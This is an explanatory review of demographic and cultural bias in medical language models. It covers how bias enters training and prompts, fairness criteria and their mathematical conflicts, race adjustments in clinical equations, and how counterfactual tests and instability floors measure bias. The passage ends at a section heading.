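# Reducing cultural and demographic bias in medical language models: methods, evidence and gaps

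## Medical language models and the points where bias can be corrected

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate text. A medical language model is either an LLM trained further on medical material or a general chatbot that doctors and patients use for medical purposes. Such a model can give different answers about two patients who have the same symptoms, history and test results and differ only in race, sex, income, language or way of speaking. The difference is a bias if the clinical facts do not justify it. Researchers have proposed ways to correct bias at nearly every stage, from the model's training text to the person who acts on its answer.

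The main medical uses of language models are triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), diagnosis, treatment advice, note writing and answering patients' questions. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of responding US physicians use at least one AI application in their practice. The association's summary gives a figure of over 80%, but that includes another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. Both figures include AI tools other than LLMs. Physicians mostly use AI for reading and writing. In the survey, 39% had it summarize research and standards of care, 28% had it document visits and billing, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis.

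Patients often use the technology without going through a clinician. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organization, found that 29% of adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Yam (2026) reported for the Pew Research Center that people use chatbots to diagnose themselves and understand lab results, among other things.

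### How a medical model is made and used

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of general text. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. This procedure does not distinguish facts of physiology from habits of speech. If "chest pain" leads to "cardiology" more often after one description of a patient than after another, the model predicts better by learning that pattern.

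The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes how Google trained MedGemma, a medical model that anyone can download. During pretraining, Google added medical images paired with text, such as chest X-rays with their reports, but no text-only medical material, because the general mixture was already large and broad. It added text-only material such as exam questions later, largely through distillation, in which a larger "teacher" model answers questions and the smaller model learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, followed. Because the teacher supplied the answers used in distillation and also wrote about 200,000 of the questions, any bias it has can pass directly to the smaller model.

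Next, someone writes a prompt. A hospital prompt might contain standing instructions, the patient's notes and a question, while someone at home might type two lines on a phone. The model produces its answer word by word, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield different advice on different runs. Small choices at this stage matter a lot. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that the model is not meant for deployment without clinical fine-tuning, and that changes to the prompt sometimes had a significant effect on its test scores. Finally, a clinician or patient reads the answer and may act on it.

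### Demographic, cultural and cognitive bias

*Debiasing large language models* (Yogarajan, Dobbie and Keegan) defines bias broadly, as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups, rooted in historical and structural imbalances of power. Medicine needs a narrower definition, in which a demographic bias is a systematic difference in a model's output between patient groups that the clinical facts do not justify. This excludes chance variation between runs and allows for cases where medical evidence supports treating groups differently.

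Cultural bias means worse or unsuitable answers for patients whose language, customs, health beliefs or health system differ from those that dominate the training text. It can occur without any mention of race or sex. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Laboratories report HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, as a percentage in the United States and in mmol/mol in Britain, and a naive conversion can invert a treatment threshold. "OD" means "once daily" to a British prescriber and "right eye" to a North American one.

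Cognitive biases are distinct from cultural and demographic ones. Anchoring, for example, is the tendency to stick with the first piece of information whatever comes after it. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models triage conversations in growing instalments and asked for an urgency rating after each one. The ratings depended mainly on the first four turns, where the patient states the main complaint. Deleting those turns changed the models' accuracy at every later point, while deleting later stretches made almost no difference. When the models could choose when to give a final rating, the best of them scored 0.295 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference answer. Three expert clinicians scored about 0.9 on the same 50 conversations.

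Anchoring on the opening lines of a clinical note is a serious defect, but a model can do it equally for every patient. A test that swaps the patient's race would then miss it, and correcting it would not remove a demographic bias. The two problems could still compound each other. If nurses record one group's complaints less fully in the opening lines, a model that anchors there will perform worse for that group.

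### How bias gets in

Bias most obviously enters medical language models through records of care, because doctors have treated groups unequally and their notes and decisions become training text. Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, cite an emergency-room study in which 57% of Black patients with limb fractures received painkillers, compared with 74% of white patients who reported similar pain. To look for a reason, they asked 222 white medical students and residents to read two mock cases, one about a Black patient and one about a white patient, then rate each patient's pain and recommend treatment. The participants also judged a list of supposed biological differences, such as the claim that Black people have thicker skin.

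About half the participants marked at least one of the false claims as possibly, probably or definitely true. Those who endorsed more of the claims rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's and recommended less accurate treatment. Those who endorsed few rated the Black patient's pain higher and showed no bias in treatment. The study measured beliefs but did not assign them, so it cannot prove that the beliefs caused the ratings. The cause hardly matters for a language model, because false beliefs and inadequate prescriptions both appear in text, and a model that predicts text well can reproduce both.

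A second precedent involves an algorithm that was not a language model. US health systems used a commercial risk score to identify patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm used predicted cost of care as a proxy for illness, but the health system spent less on Black patients because access to care was unequal. Correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The error was easy to miss because cost was, by some measures, a good proxy for health. Fine-tuning a medical model to match clinicians' past decisions carries the same risk, because those decisions are a proxy for what patients needed, and a model that fits them more closely also reproduces their errors more closely.

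Some groups are barely represented in the data. MedGemma's developers trained it on 182,806 questions from Indian medical entrance exams but only 1,003 from a pan-African set. Their test for the African material had 25 questions, so the rise from 52% to 56% that they report for the small version of MedGemma 1.5 amounts to one more right answer. This shortage of data gives the model little to learn from and makes it hard for developers to tell how well it has learned.

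Training on general text also introduces stereotypes. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) reviews work in which GPT-4, asked to write patient vignettes (short written cases), consistently paired diseases with demographic groups in stereotyped ways. Later safety training does not reliably remove such patterns; *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which they persisted.

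Bias can also enter after training, through the patient's notes. Stigmatizing language is wording that doubts, blames or demeans the patient. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found that models' clinical decisions got worse as researchers added more of this language to cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. This can happen even when the patient's group stays the same. But if clinicians use such language more often about some groups than others, those groups will be harmed more.

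### Where a correction can go

Each of these routes suggests a place to intervene.

| Stage | How the correction works | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add missing groups, filter out biased text, or copy cases with the patient's identity swapped | Developer, or a hospital that trains its own copy |
| Fine-tuning | Train further on chosen examples, or on pairs of answers with the better one marked (preference optimization) | Developer, or a hospital that trains its own copy |
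| Internal activations | Find the pattern of internal numbers that tracks the patient's group, and weaken it while the model runs | Developer, or a hospital that runs an open model |
| Prompt | Tell the model to disregard identity unless it is clinically relevant, or have it write out reasoning steps first (chain-of-thought) | Developer, hospital or user |
| Input | Strip identity cues or stigmatizing wording from the case before the model processes it | Hospital, or a user by hand |
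| Output | Have a person or a second program check the answer before anyone acts on it | Developer, hospital or user |

The last column depends heavily on how a hospital acquires its model. According to Artsi and colleagues, it can license a ready-made cloud model, fine-tune an open one on its own machines, or buy a commercial service for a single task. The buyer of a closed service generally cannot access the model's internals and has to work on its inputs and outputs. A patient at home can change the wording of the question and perhaps ask again.

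Each of these corrections has drawbacks. Yogarajan and colleagues point out that swapping identities in training data can contradict the rest of the passage. Changing "she" to "he" in an obstetric note, for example, produces nonsense. Written-out reasoning slows replies: Artsi and colleagues put the extra text at two to four times the usual amount, enough to stretch a reply to five or ten seconds, which they consider too slow for high-volume work. Checking and correcting the output also adds delay, and according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), it can introduce new errors from the outside source used for the correction.

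### One patient with chest pain, under two identities

Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues (2021), in *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations*, filmed two professional actors, a white man and a Black woman, performing the same script in the same clothes. The patient in the script is 65, felt oddly tired and short of breath after a morning walk, and doesn't think it's a big deal. The patient's father had a heart attack in his early 60s. The study's 840 clinicians each watched one of the two films and saw the same abnormal electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity).

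The clinicians chose between four plans: low-dose aspirin and a return visit in a week, which is unsafe; low-dose aspirin and a stress test within three days; full-dose aspirin and referral to the emergency department, which the guidelines recommend; or an urgent invasive procedure, which is excessive. Before any discussion with colleagues, they chose the emergency department in 22% of responses for the man and 14% for the woman. Their estimates of the two patients' risk were equally accurate, so the gap arose between judging the risk and choosing a plan.

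If a model were trained on thousands of charts containing those decisions, "Return in one week" would become slightly more probable after "Black woman" than after "white man". Real records contain similar differences. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a study of 808 women eligible for statins, standard drugs for preventing heart attacks, in which Black women had lower odds of reporting that they took one (odds ratio 0.53). A developer could balance the charts by adding copies with the identities swapped. But 78% of the recommendations for the white man also missed the guideline, so balanced data would mostly teach the model to undertreat both patients equally. Fine-tuning on the guideline's answer, emergency referral for both, avoids this by changing the target, the same change that the cost algorithm needed.

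A hospital with access to the model's internals could instead try to weaken whatever activation pattern represents "Black woman" while the model works on the case. But a patient's sex is sometimes relevant to the diagnosis, so weakening the pattern may remove useful information along with the bias.

A patient's identity enters the prompt through a stated label, a name, or the way she tells her story. The hospital can instruct the model to ignore her identity, or delete the label beforehand, although her phrasing may still reveal it. It can also run the case under two identities and send it to a doctor when the answers disagree. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* reports much the same comparison, made in May 2023. On one vignette, a chatbot suggested coronary artery disease for Black men, white men and white women, but not for Black women or for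 Hispanic patients of either sex. The researchers kept only the first response to each version, so some of that pattern may be due to chance.

In the final stage, the model's answer reaches a doctor. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed the chest-pain films to 50 physicians, who answered four clinical questions and could then revise their answers with help from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman, so the gap between the groups barely changed, from 16 points to 15. The initial gap was in the opposite direction to the one Centola and colleagues had found. Goh and colleagues suggest that having a researcher watching may have changed the doctors' behaviour.

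This result does not show that the model is unbiased, because every physician received the same prepared GPT-4 answer on the first two questions, whichever patient they saw. The trial therefore tested how physicians respond to even-handed advice, but not how they would respond to biased advice. When the researchers repeated their prompts in May 2024, GPT-4 sometimes recommended the stress test where it had earlier recommended the emergency department.

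Finding out whether a correction works takes several kinds of evidence. Counterfactual tests, which change only the patient's identity and compare the answers, can show whether a particular model treats the two versions of a case differently. Controlled experiments apply a correction and repeat the comparison to see whether the gap shrinks and how accuracy changes. Tests in other languages and health systems check whether the result holds outside the original setting. Patient records supply real cases instead of invented ones, but real patients differ in far more than identity. Studies of clinicians and of systems in actual use are needed to show whether anyone gets better care.

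## What counts as fair: criteria and clinically justified differences

Any test of a bias correction relies on a standard of fairness, and researchers have proposed several that cannot all hold at once. Most of the theory comes from work on risk scores and yes-or-no classifiers, such as those courts use to predict reoffending. It also applies to a language model whenever the model's answer amounts to a decision, such as whether a patient should go to the emergency department.

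### Five criteria for a triage model

Suppose a model either flags a patient as urgent or does not. Let Y = 1 if the patient needs urgent care, Ŷ = 1 if the model flags the patient, and G be the patient's group. Then P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) is the share of Group 1 that the model flags.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2)

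Under demographic parity, a model that sends 20% of men to the emergency department must also send 20% of women, regardless of how many in each group are ill. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this criterion well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. It is also hard to justify in triage, which is meant to find the people who are ill.

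Equalized odds requires equal error rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = 2), for y = 1 and y = 0

Equalized odds requires a model to flag patients who need urgent care at the same rate in every group (equal sensitivity) and to wrongly flag patients who do not need it at the same rate in every group (equal false-positive rate). Equal opportunity, a weaker criterion, requires only equal sensitivity.

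Calibration within groups applies to a model that gives a probability S instead of a yes or no:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 2) = s

Under calibration within groups, if the model gives patients a 30% risk, 30% of them in each group must turn out to need urgent care. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that if this fails, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. Predictive parity is the equivalent criterion for yes-or-no flags, and requires that the same proportion of flagged patients need urgent care in both groups.

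Counterfactual fairness is about one patient at a time. With X for everything else in the record, and Ŷ(G←2) for the answer the model would have given had this patient belonged to Group 2, it requires:

P(Ŷ(G←1) = 1 | X = x, G = 1) = P(Ŷ(G←2) = 1 | X = x, G = 1)

Under one criterion of fairness, a model's triage decision must stay the same when only the patient's group changes. *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) describes this as a common way to think about fairness in language models, and counterfactual tests are based on it.

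Minimax fairness looks only at the worst-served group. Among the available models h, the developer picks the one that achieves:

min over h of (max over g of Error(h, g))

For triage, minimax fairness could mean choosing the version with the fewest missed emergencies in whichever group it serves worst, even if another version has a better average. Poulain and colleagues use the term more loosely, for the largest difference between any two groups in the probability of a "yes". A model that is equally bad for everyone gets a perfect zero on their measure but does poorly on minimax fairness in the strict sense.

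### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients have disease rates of 20% and 10%. A model that correctly flags 80% of the ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones in each group satisfies equalized odds.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 100 |
| Ill patients flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Ill patients missed | 40 | 20 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 90 |
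| All patients flagged | 240 | 170 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 47% |

The model fails demographic parity because it flags 24% of Group 1 and 17% of Group 2. It also fails predictive parity because two in three flags are correct in Group 1, but fewer than half are in Group 2. Both differences arise because Group 2 has fewer ill people to find and more healthy people to flag by mistake, not because of how the model handles individual patients.

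Chouldechova gives the equation that ties these quantities together. If p is the disease rate, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flags that are right, FPR the false-positive rate and FNR the share of ill patients missed, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For 67% of Group 2's flags to be correct while the model still finds 80% of the group's ill patients, the group's false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to 4.4%, or from 90 false alarms to 40. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) describes this reduction as necessary for having equal sensitivity and equal predictive value together. The model would have to become better at ruling out disease in Group 2 than in Group 1. If it cannot, the hospital can raise the threshold for Group 2, but the model would then miss more of that group's ill patients.

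Demographic parity does worse because flagging 240 people in Group 2 means adding 70, of whom at most 20 are ill, so at least 50 are new false alarms. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that when disease rates differ, demographic parity and equalized odds can hold together only if the model flags ill and healthy people at the same rate, which makes the flag useless. Combining demographic parity with predictive parity would require the model to find ill patients in Group 2 at twice the rate it does in Group 1. If it found 80% of the ill patients in Group 2, it would miss 120 of the 200 in Group 1.

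The conflict first drew wide attention with COMPAS, a score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that the score wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova showed that the first finding follows from the second when reoffending rates differ, and in these data the rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

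Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general version for risk scores. Their three conditions are calibration within groups, an equal average score for ill patients across groups, and an equal average score for healthy patients across groups. In a calibrated score, the risks of everyone in a group add up to the number of ill people in it. If x is the average score of the ill, y is that of the healthy and p is the group's disease rate, then px + (1 − p)y = p, or y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. So a score can meet all three conditions only if it never errs or the disease rates are equal. It can come close to meeting all three only if it is nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including doctors' estimates.

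Counterfactual tests dominate research on medical language models. In these tests, every case appears under both identities, so both groups have the same illnesses at the same rates, as long as identity is not itself evidence about the disease. The fairness criteria then no longer conflict. A model could satisfy all of them on the test cases and still have to fail at least one in a real clinic, where illness rates differ between groups.

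The disease rates can also be wrong. If doctors miss more cases in Group 2, part of the difference between 20% and 10% is undiagnosed disease, and some of the 90 "false alarms" are real cases.

### When identity should change the answer

A clinically justified difference is a difference in care between groups that medical evidence supports. Poulain and colleagues warn that anyone building counterfactual questions must check them for such differences, and give pregnancy, an easy case, as their example.

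Clinically justified differences are harder to identify for heart attacks. Women have symptoms such as nausea, breathlessness and jaw pain more often than men do, although chest pain is the most common symptom in both. A model should therefore not rule out a heart attack because a woman's symptoms differ from the usual male pattern. Fewer women than men have heart disease at a given age, but this does not justify a slower referral for the woman in Centola and colleagues' films, because her ECG was already abnormal. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, cite evidence that doctors disproportionately misdiagnose heart disease in women.

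The heart example uses group information both to fill in for missing facts and to override facts already in the record, and these two uses are easy to confuse. Suppose the "flag" in the worked case is a blood test with the same accuracy, and the doctor knows nothing else about the patient. A positive result then means a 67% chance of disease for someone in Group 1 and 47% for someone in Group 2, and it is sound to take the group's disease rate into account. If the test were instead 1,000 times as likely to be positive in an ill patient as in a healthy one, the chances would be 99.6% and 99.1%. A model that still rated the Group 2 patient much lower would be using the group's rate to override the facts.

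In *Medical educators' perceptions of race in clinical practice*, teachers of medicine named sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, more often than any other condition as one whose risk differs by race. Race is a rough guide to who carries the gene, which is found in people of Mediterranean, Middle Eastern and South Asian descent as well as African descent. It can help a doctor decide whom to test, but it adds nothing to the diagnosis once the test result is in the record.

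Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, build one of their tests on this distinction. They ask a model whether a patient's notes contain evidence of a condition such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). The condition is more common among Black patients, but the question is about this patient's history, so the population rate should not affect the answer. They also reject demographic parity as a goal, because enforcing it can make a model ignore relevant clinical features that correlate with race.

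A clinical difference between groups can look justified for decades and then lose its support, as happened with race in estimates of kidney function. Doctors make these estimates from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, recount that a widely used 1999 equation included race on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average. It raised every Black patient's estimate by 21%, and later equations raised it by 16% or 8%. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. With the 21% increase, a Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 got 21.8 instead, and had to get sicker before waiting time could start.

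A task force of two US kidney organizations recommended dropping the race term in 2021. The national transplant network ended its use in transplant decisions in July 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to credit Black candidates for the waiting time they had lost. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports a national study in which 21,119 candidates gained a median of 1.7 years of credit. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, with no significant change for other candidates. Removing the term did not by itself repair the harm. At the Chicago centre that Obayemi and colleagues studied, only 109 of 274 eligible patients gained time, largely because the hospital could not find qualifying old laboratory results for another 104.

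Removing the race term from kidney function estimates can harm Black patients in cancer treatment. A lower estimate gets a patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it can also mean a lower dose of chemotherapy. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients from early-stage drug trials. Without the race term, 61% to 163% more patients, depending on the drug, would be ineligible for the drug or need a reduced or otherwise adjusted dose. This does not prove that the old doses were right, but it shows that judging a correction to an estimate requires knowing which decisions depend on it.

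A better measurement may remove the need for race in equations that estimate kidney function. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reviews studies with conflicting findings on how much accuracy the creatinine equations lose without race. In equations based on cystatin C, a different blood marker, including race made no difference to accuracy.

### Should a model ignore identity?

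The case for removing race from clinical algorithms extends beyond the kidney equation. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* sets out the main concerns. Judging individuals by their group's average resembles racial profiling. Race is also a social category whose links with health reflect racism and unequal living conditions, so including it in a formula can make race look biological. Leaving it out may also make little difference to a model's performance. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, a model had an AUC of 0.682 with race and ethnicity and 0.677 without them. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

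Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, make the best case for including race. They predicted colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults, 69% of them Black. A family history of the disease raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants but had no detectable effect among Black participants, probably because their records captured family history less reliably. "No family history" in a Black patient's record often meant that nobody had asked or that the patient did not know. A model without race gave that entry the same weight for everyone and so underestimated Black participants' risk. Including race raised the Black share of the half of participants with the higher predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, which would bring more Black patients in for screening.

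This result complicates the rule about facts in the record, because the race term gives less weight to a fact that is recorded unreliably. In Zink and colleagues' study, AUC among Black participants moved only from 0.608 to 0.611, even though the set of people flagged changed substantially. A near-identical AUC in the breast cancer model therefore does not show that omitting race was harmless.

Ignoring race does not guarantee equal treatment. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* notes that the cost-based algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs did not explicitly use race. The effect of omitting race also varies by group and by model. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* found that removing race from a model of life expectancy would make more African Americans, but fewer Hispanic and Asian Americans, eligible for lung screening. Removing race from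 a separate model of lung cancer risk reduced the share of African Americans with future lung cancer who would qualify.

Zink and colleagues accept that a race term can do harm when the outcome used for training is biased, and that better records would be preferable. *Predictably unequal* adds that the ethical objection to using race depends on the decision. When everyone wants the same result, such as a donor organ, using race moves one person ahead of another. The objection is weaker when a patient and doctor are deciding whether to use a statin, because both want the most accurate prediction.

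Zink and colleagues' argument gives little support to a language model that uses race without being instructed to. They estimated their race effect from recorded cancers, as a coefficient that anyone can read and challenge. A language model's race effect comes from text that mixes epidemiology with stereotype, and there is no single coefficient to inspect. The sensible default is for the model to ignore identity unless someone can name a medical reason to use it and show that doing so improves predictions.

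Standard tests of language models would miss a failure to make such exceptions. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 reward a model for treating all groups the same. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which called for distinguishing between groups, and tested ten models from 2024 on them. The two models that did best on older fairness tests, with scores of 0.95 or more, rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models were better at telling when a distinction was appropriate, but no better at recognizing real differences. The questions covered topics such as law, religion and jobs, but not medical reasons for treating groups differently, so the size of the problem in medicine remains unclear.

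### Levelling down and over-correction

Levelling down means closing a gap between groups by making results worse for the better-served group, with no gain for the other. Suppose a model finds 80% of the ill patients in Group 1 and 60% in Group 2. Lowering the rate in Group 1 to 60% would close the gap, but the model would miss 40 more of Group 1's 200 ill patients and find no more in Group 2.

Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why standard methods tend to do this, even though no developer would intend it. A developer usually looks for the most accurate model with a gap near zero. Flipping the model's least certain decisions shrinks the gap with the least loss of accuracy, because many of those decisions were wrong anyway. This changes some uncertain "low risk" answers to "high risk" in the worse-served group, which catches more disease, but it also changes some uncertain "high risk" answers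 to "low risk" in the better-served group, which helps nobody. Raising detection only in the worse-served group would mean flipping answers the model is more certain about, which would reduce accuracy more. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that the better-served group did worse when they ran examples from two popular fairness toolkits on income and credit data. Reports that give only the gap don't show this loss.

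A loss for one group is not levelling down if it makes a gain for the other group possible. For example, a clinic with 100 urgent appointments can give more to Group 2 only by giving fewer to Group 1. Such trade-offs rarely justify worse advice from a language model, because good advice to one patient does not use up anything another patient needs.

Equalizing treatment rates can hurt the group it is meant to help. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example in which an untreated patient has a utility of −0.4. Treatment raises this to 0 without side effects and lowers it to −0.8 with them, so it is worthwhile only when side effects are less than 50% likely. If minority patients meet that condition less often, demographic parity means treating some who will probably be harmed and withholding treatment from majority patients who would benefit. In the economic model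 in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), requiring equal accuracy can also harm disadvantaged patients, because doctors who earn money from using AI change when they use it.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead, such as a sensitivity of at least 75% in every group. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) describes a stricter rule, based on the medical duties to do good and avoid harm, under which no group's performance may fall. Minimax fairness needs a similar no-harm condition alongside it. If Group 2 is stuck at 60%, a minimax rule treats 80% and 60% for Group 1 as equally acceptable.

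Over-correction reverses the direction of a bias. A model that learned from Centola and colleagues' clinicians would send the white man to the emergency department more often than the Black woman (22% versus 14%), and too strong a correction might reverse those figures. The gap would still be eight points, so only a signed measure would reveal the change. Averages can also hide over-correction if the model overshoots in some cases and falls short in others. The kidney equations may be a real example, since the old ones overestimated Black patients' kidney function and the 2021 equation, according to *When equations disagree*, tends to overestimate everyone else's.

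A correction can also erase a true difference without reversing it. When Wang and colleagues told models to be unbiased, the models did worse on nearly every test of recognizing group differences. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences led models to draw distinctions where none belonged.

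### What swapping a word leaves out

Counterfactual fairness is a claim about cause and effect. If the woman with chest pain had always been a white man, her income, neighbourhood, doctors, past tests and diagnoses might have been different, as might the wording of her notes. Predicting the model's answer in that case requires a causal theory of how these depend on race and sex. A counterfactual test changes only the demographic label, so it measures the label's direct effect and misses any bias that reaches the model through other information, such as the wording of her notes.

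Those other routes matter in practice. Only 4.3% of the hospital discharge summaries that Ahsan and Wallace studied mention race, yet a single feature of a model's internal activity separated Black from white patients better than chance. A model could therefore pass every label swap and still treat the two groups' real notes differently. Failing a swap is more informative than passing, because a model whose answer changes reliably with the label, without a medical reason, is biased under any causal theory.

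Even that inference depends on the swap producing a believable patient. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added openings such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to 150 medical exam questions and compared each answer with the answer to the original question. Answers changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons, a figure that includes random variation between runs. If a question did not open with an age, the program supplied 45, even when the patient was a newborn. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues therefore call their method "a stress test rather than a clean causal intervention". Comparing the six altered versions of each question with one another would remove much of this problem, because all six give the same age.

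## How counterfactual tests measure bias and the effect of a correction

Researchers run a counterfactual test in five steps: they choose cases in which identity should not affect the answer, vary the demographic cue, hold everything else fixed, score the model's decisions, and compare the versions of each case. A mistake at any step, such as the 45-year-old newborns in Deb Purkayastha and colleagues' work, can hide a bias or create the appearance of one.

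### Building the test

Choosing the cases takes medical judgement. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) used questions about seeking medical care that doctors had checked to make sure the right answer did not depend on who was asking. They still warn that the answer sometimes might, as with the symptoms of a heart attack. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) list in advance which differences would be medically defensible, and in which direction. For example, a patient with limited English may reasonably get an earlier follow-up appointment, but not a later one. They allow no differences based on insurance in decisions about pain relief or urgency. No clinician has ruled on the list, so one should check it before other testers rely on it.

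The simplest way to cue a patient's identity is to state it. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) wrote cases such as a 38-year-old with three hours of flank pain who is vomiting and pacing the room. One line introduces the patient as, for example, "a 38-year-old Black woman", and only the race and sex in that line change, across eight combinations. A pilot version also included the patient's own pain rating, but Young and Matthews removed it because the models anchored on that number, so identity could have little effect on their responses.

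It is hard to change one attribute of a patient while holding the rest of the description fixed. An early version of Bellibatlu and colleagues' test added "with limited English proficiency" to some descriptions and nothing to the others, so the descriptions differed in length as well as in the patient's English proficiency. The later version gives every patient either "full English" or "limited English". It also has three controls: one repeats the original description exactly, another adds an irrelevant detail such as eye colour, and the third uses an invented nationality to measure the effect of a rare word. A difference between groups is credible only to the extent that it exceeds the largest difference produced by these controls.

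Scoring is easiest when the model must pick from fixed answers, such as yes or no to intensive care. The tester compares answers to different versions of the same case, because a kidney stone calls for stronger painkillers than a mild back strain, whoever the patient is. Two common measures are the gap and the flip rate. The gap is the difference between the two versions in how often the model chooses an action, and its sign shows which version gets that action more often. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes when the cue changes.

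### The instability floor

Some flips come from the model's randomness, not the patient's identity. The instability floor is the share of cases in which the decision changes when the same input is run again. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured it with FairMedAgent, their software for testing clinical agents, which are models that work through a case in several steps. The agent rates urgency, orders tests, decides on admission and intensive care, prescribes, and writes up the case. It receives the same result for a given test regardless of the patient's identity.

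They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times without changing anything, then compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions. With their main model, which its host identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, the decision differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%. This baseline rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with a controlled drug. The second figure may be high partly because the prompt gave no criteria for caution. Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 came out the same way all ten times, so all the disagreement came from the other 21.

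Across six models, the floor over all decisions ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range. A tester therefore cannot use another model's floor, or one figure for every decision. Sixteen cases is a small sample, and an earlier run with four cases put the main model's floor at 13.6%.

The same team's trial run shows how easily random variation can be mistaken for bias. Over four cases, changing the description to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, altered 6 of 24 decisions, but repeating the original description altered 5 of 24. The comparison was also flawed, because the model had declined one of the original prompts and the researchers had reworded it without rewording the matching prompt with the changed description.

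Testers can lower the floor of random answer changes, but doing so changes the system under test. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero eliminated the floor for three of the four models that researchers ran on their own machine and lowered it to 2.7% for the fourth. A model on an outside company's servers still had a floor of 2.3% at that setting. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the main model's floor. If a hospital's system samples at random, the test should too. At temperature zero, a model always picks its most probable word, so a test of one-word answers would detect a cue that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% but miss one that moves it from 60% to 90%.

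### Why a flip rate near the floor does not rule out bias

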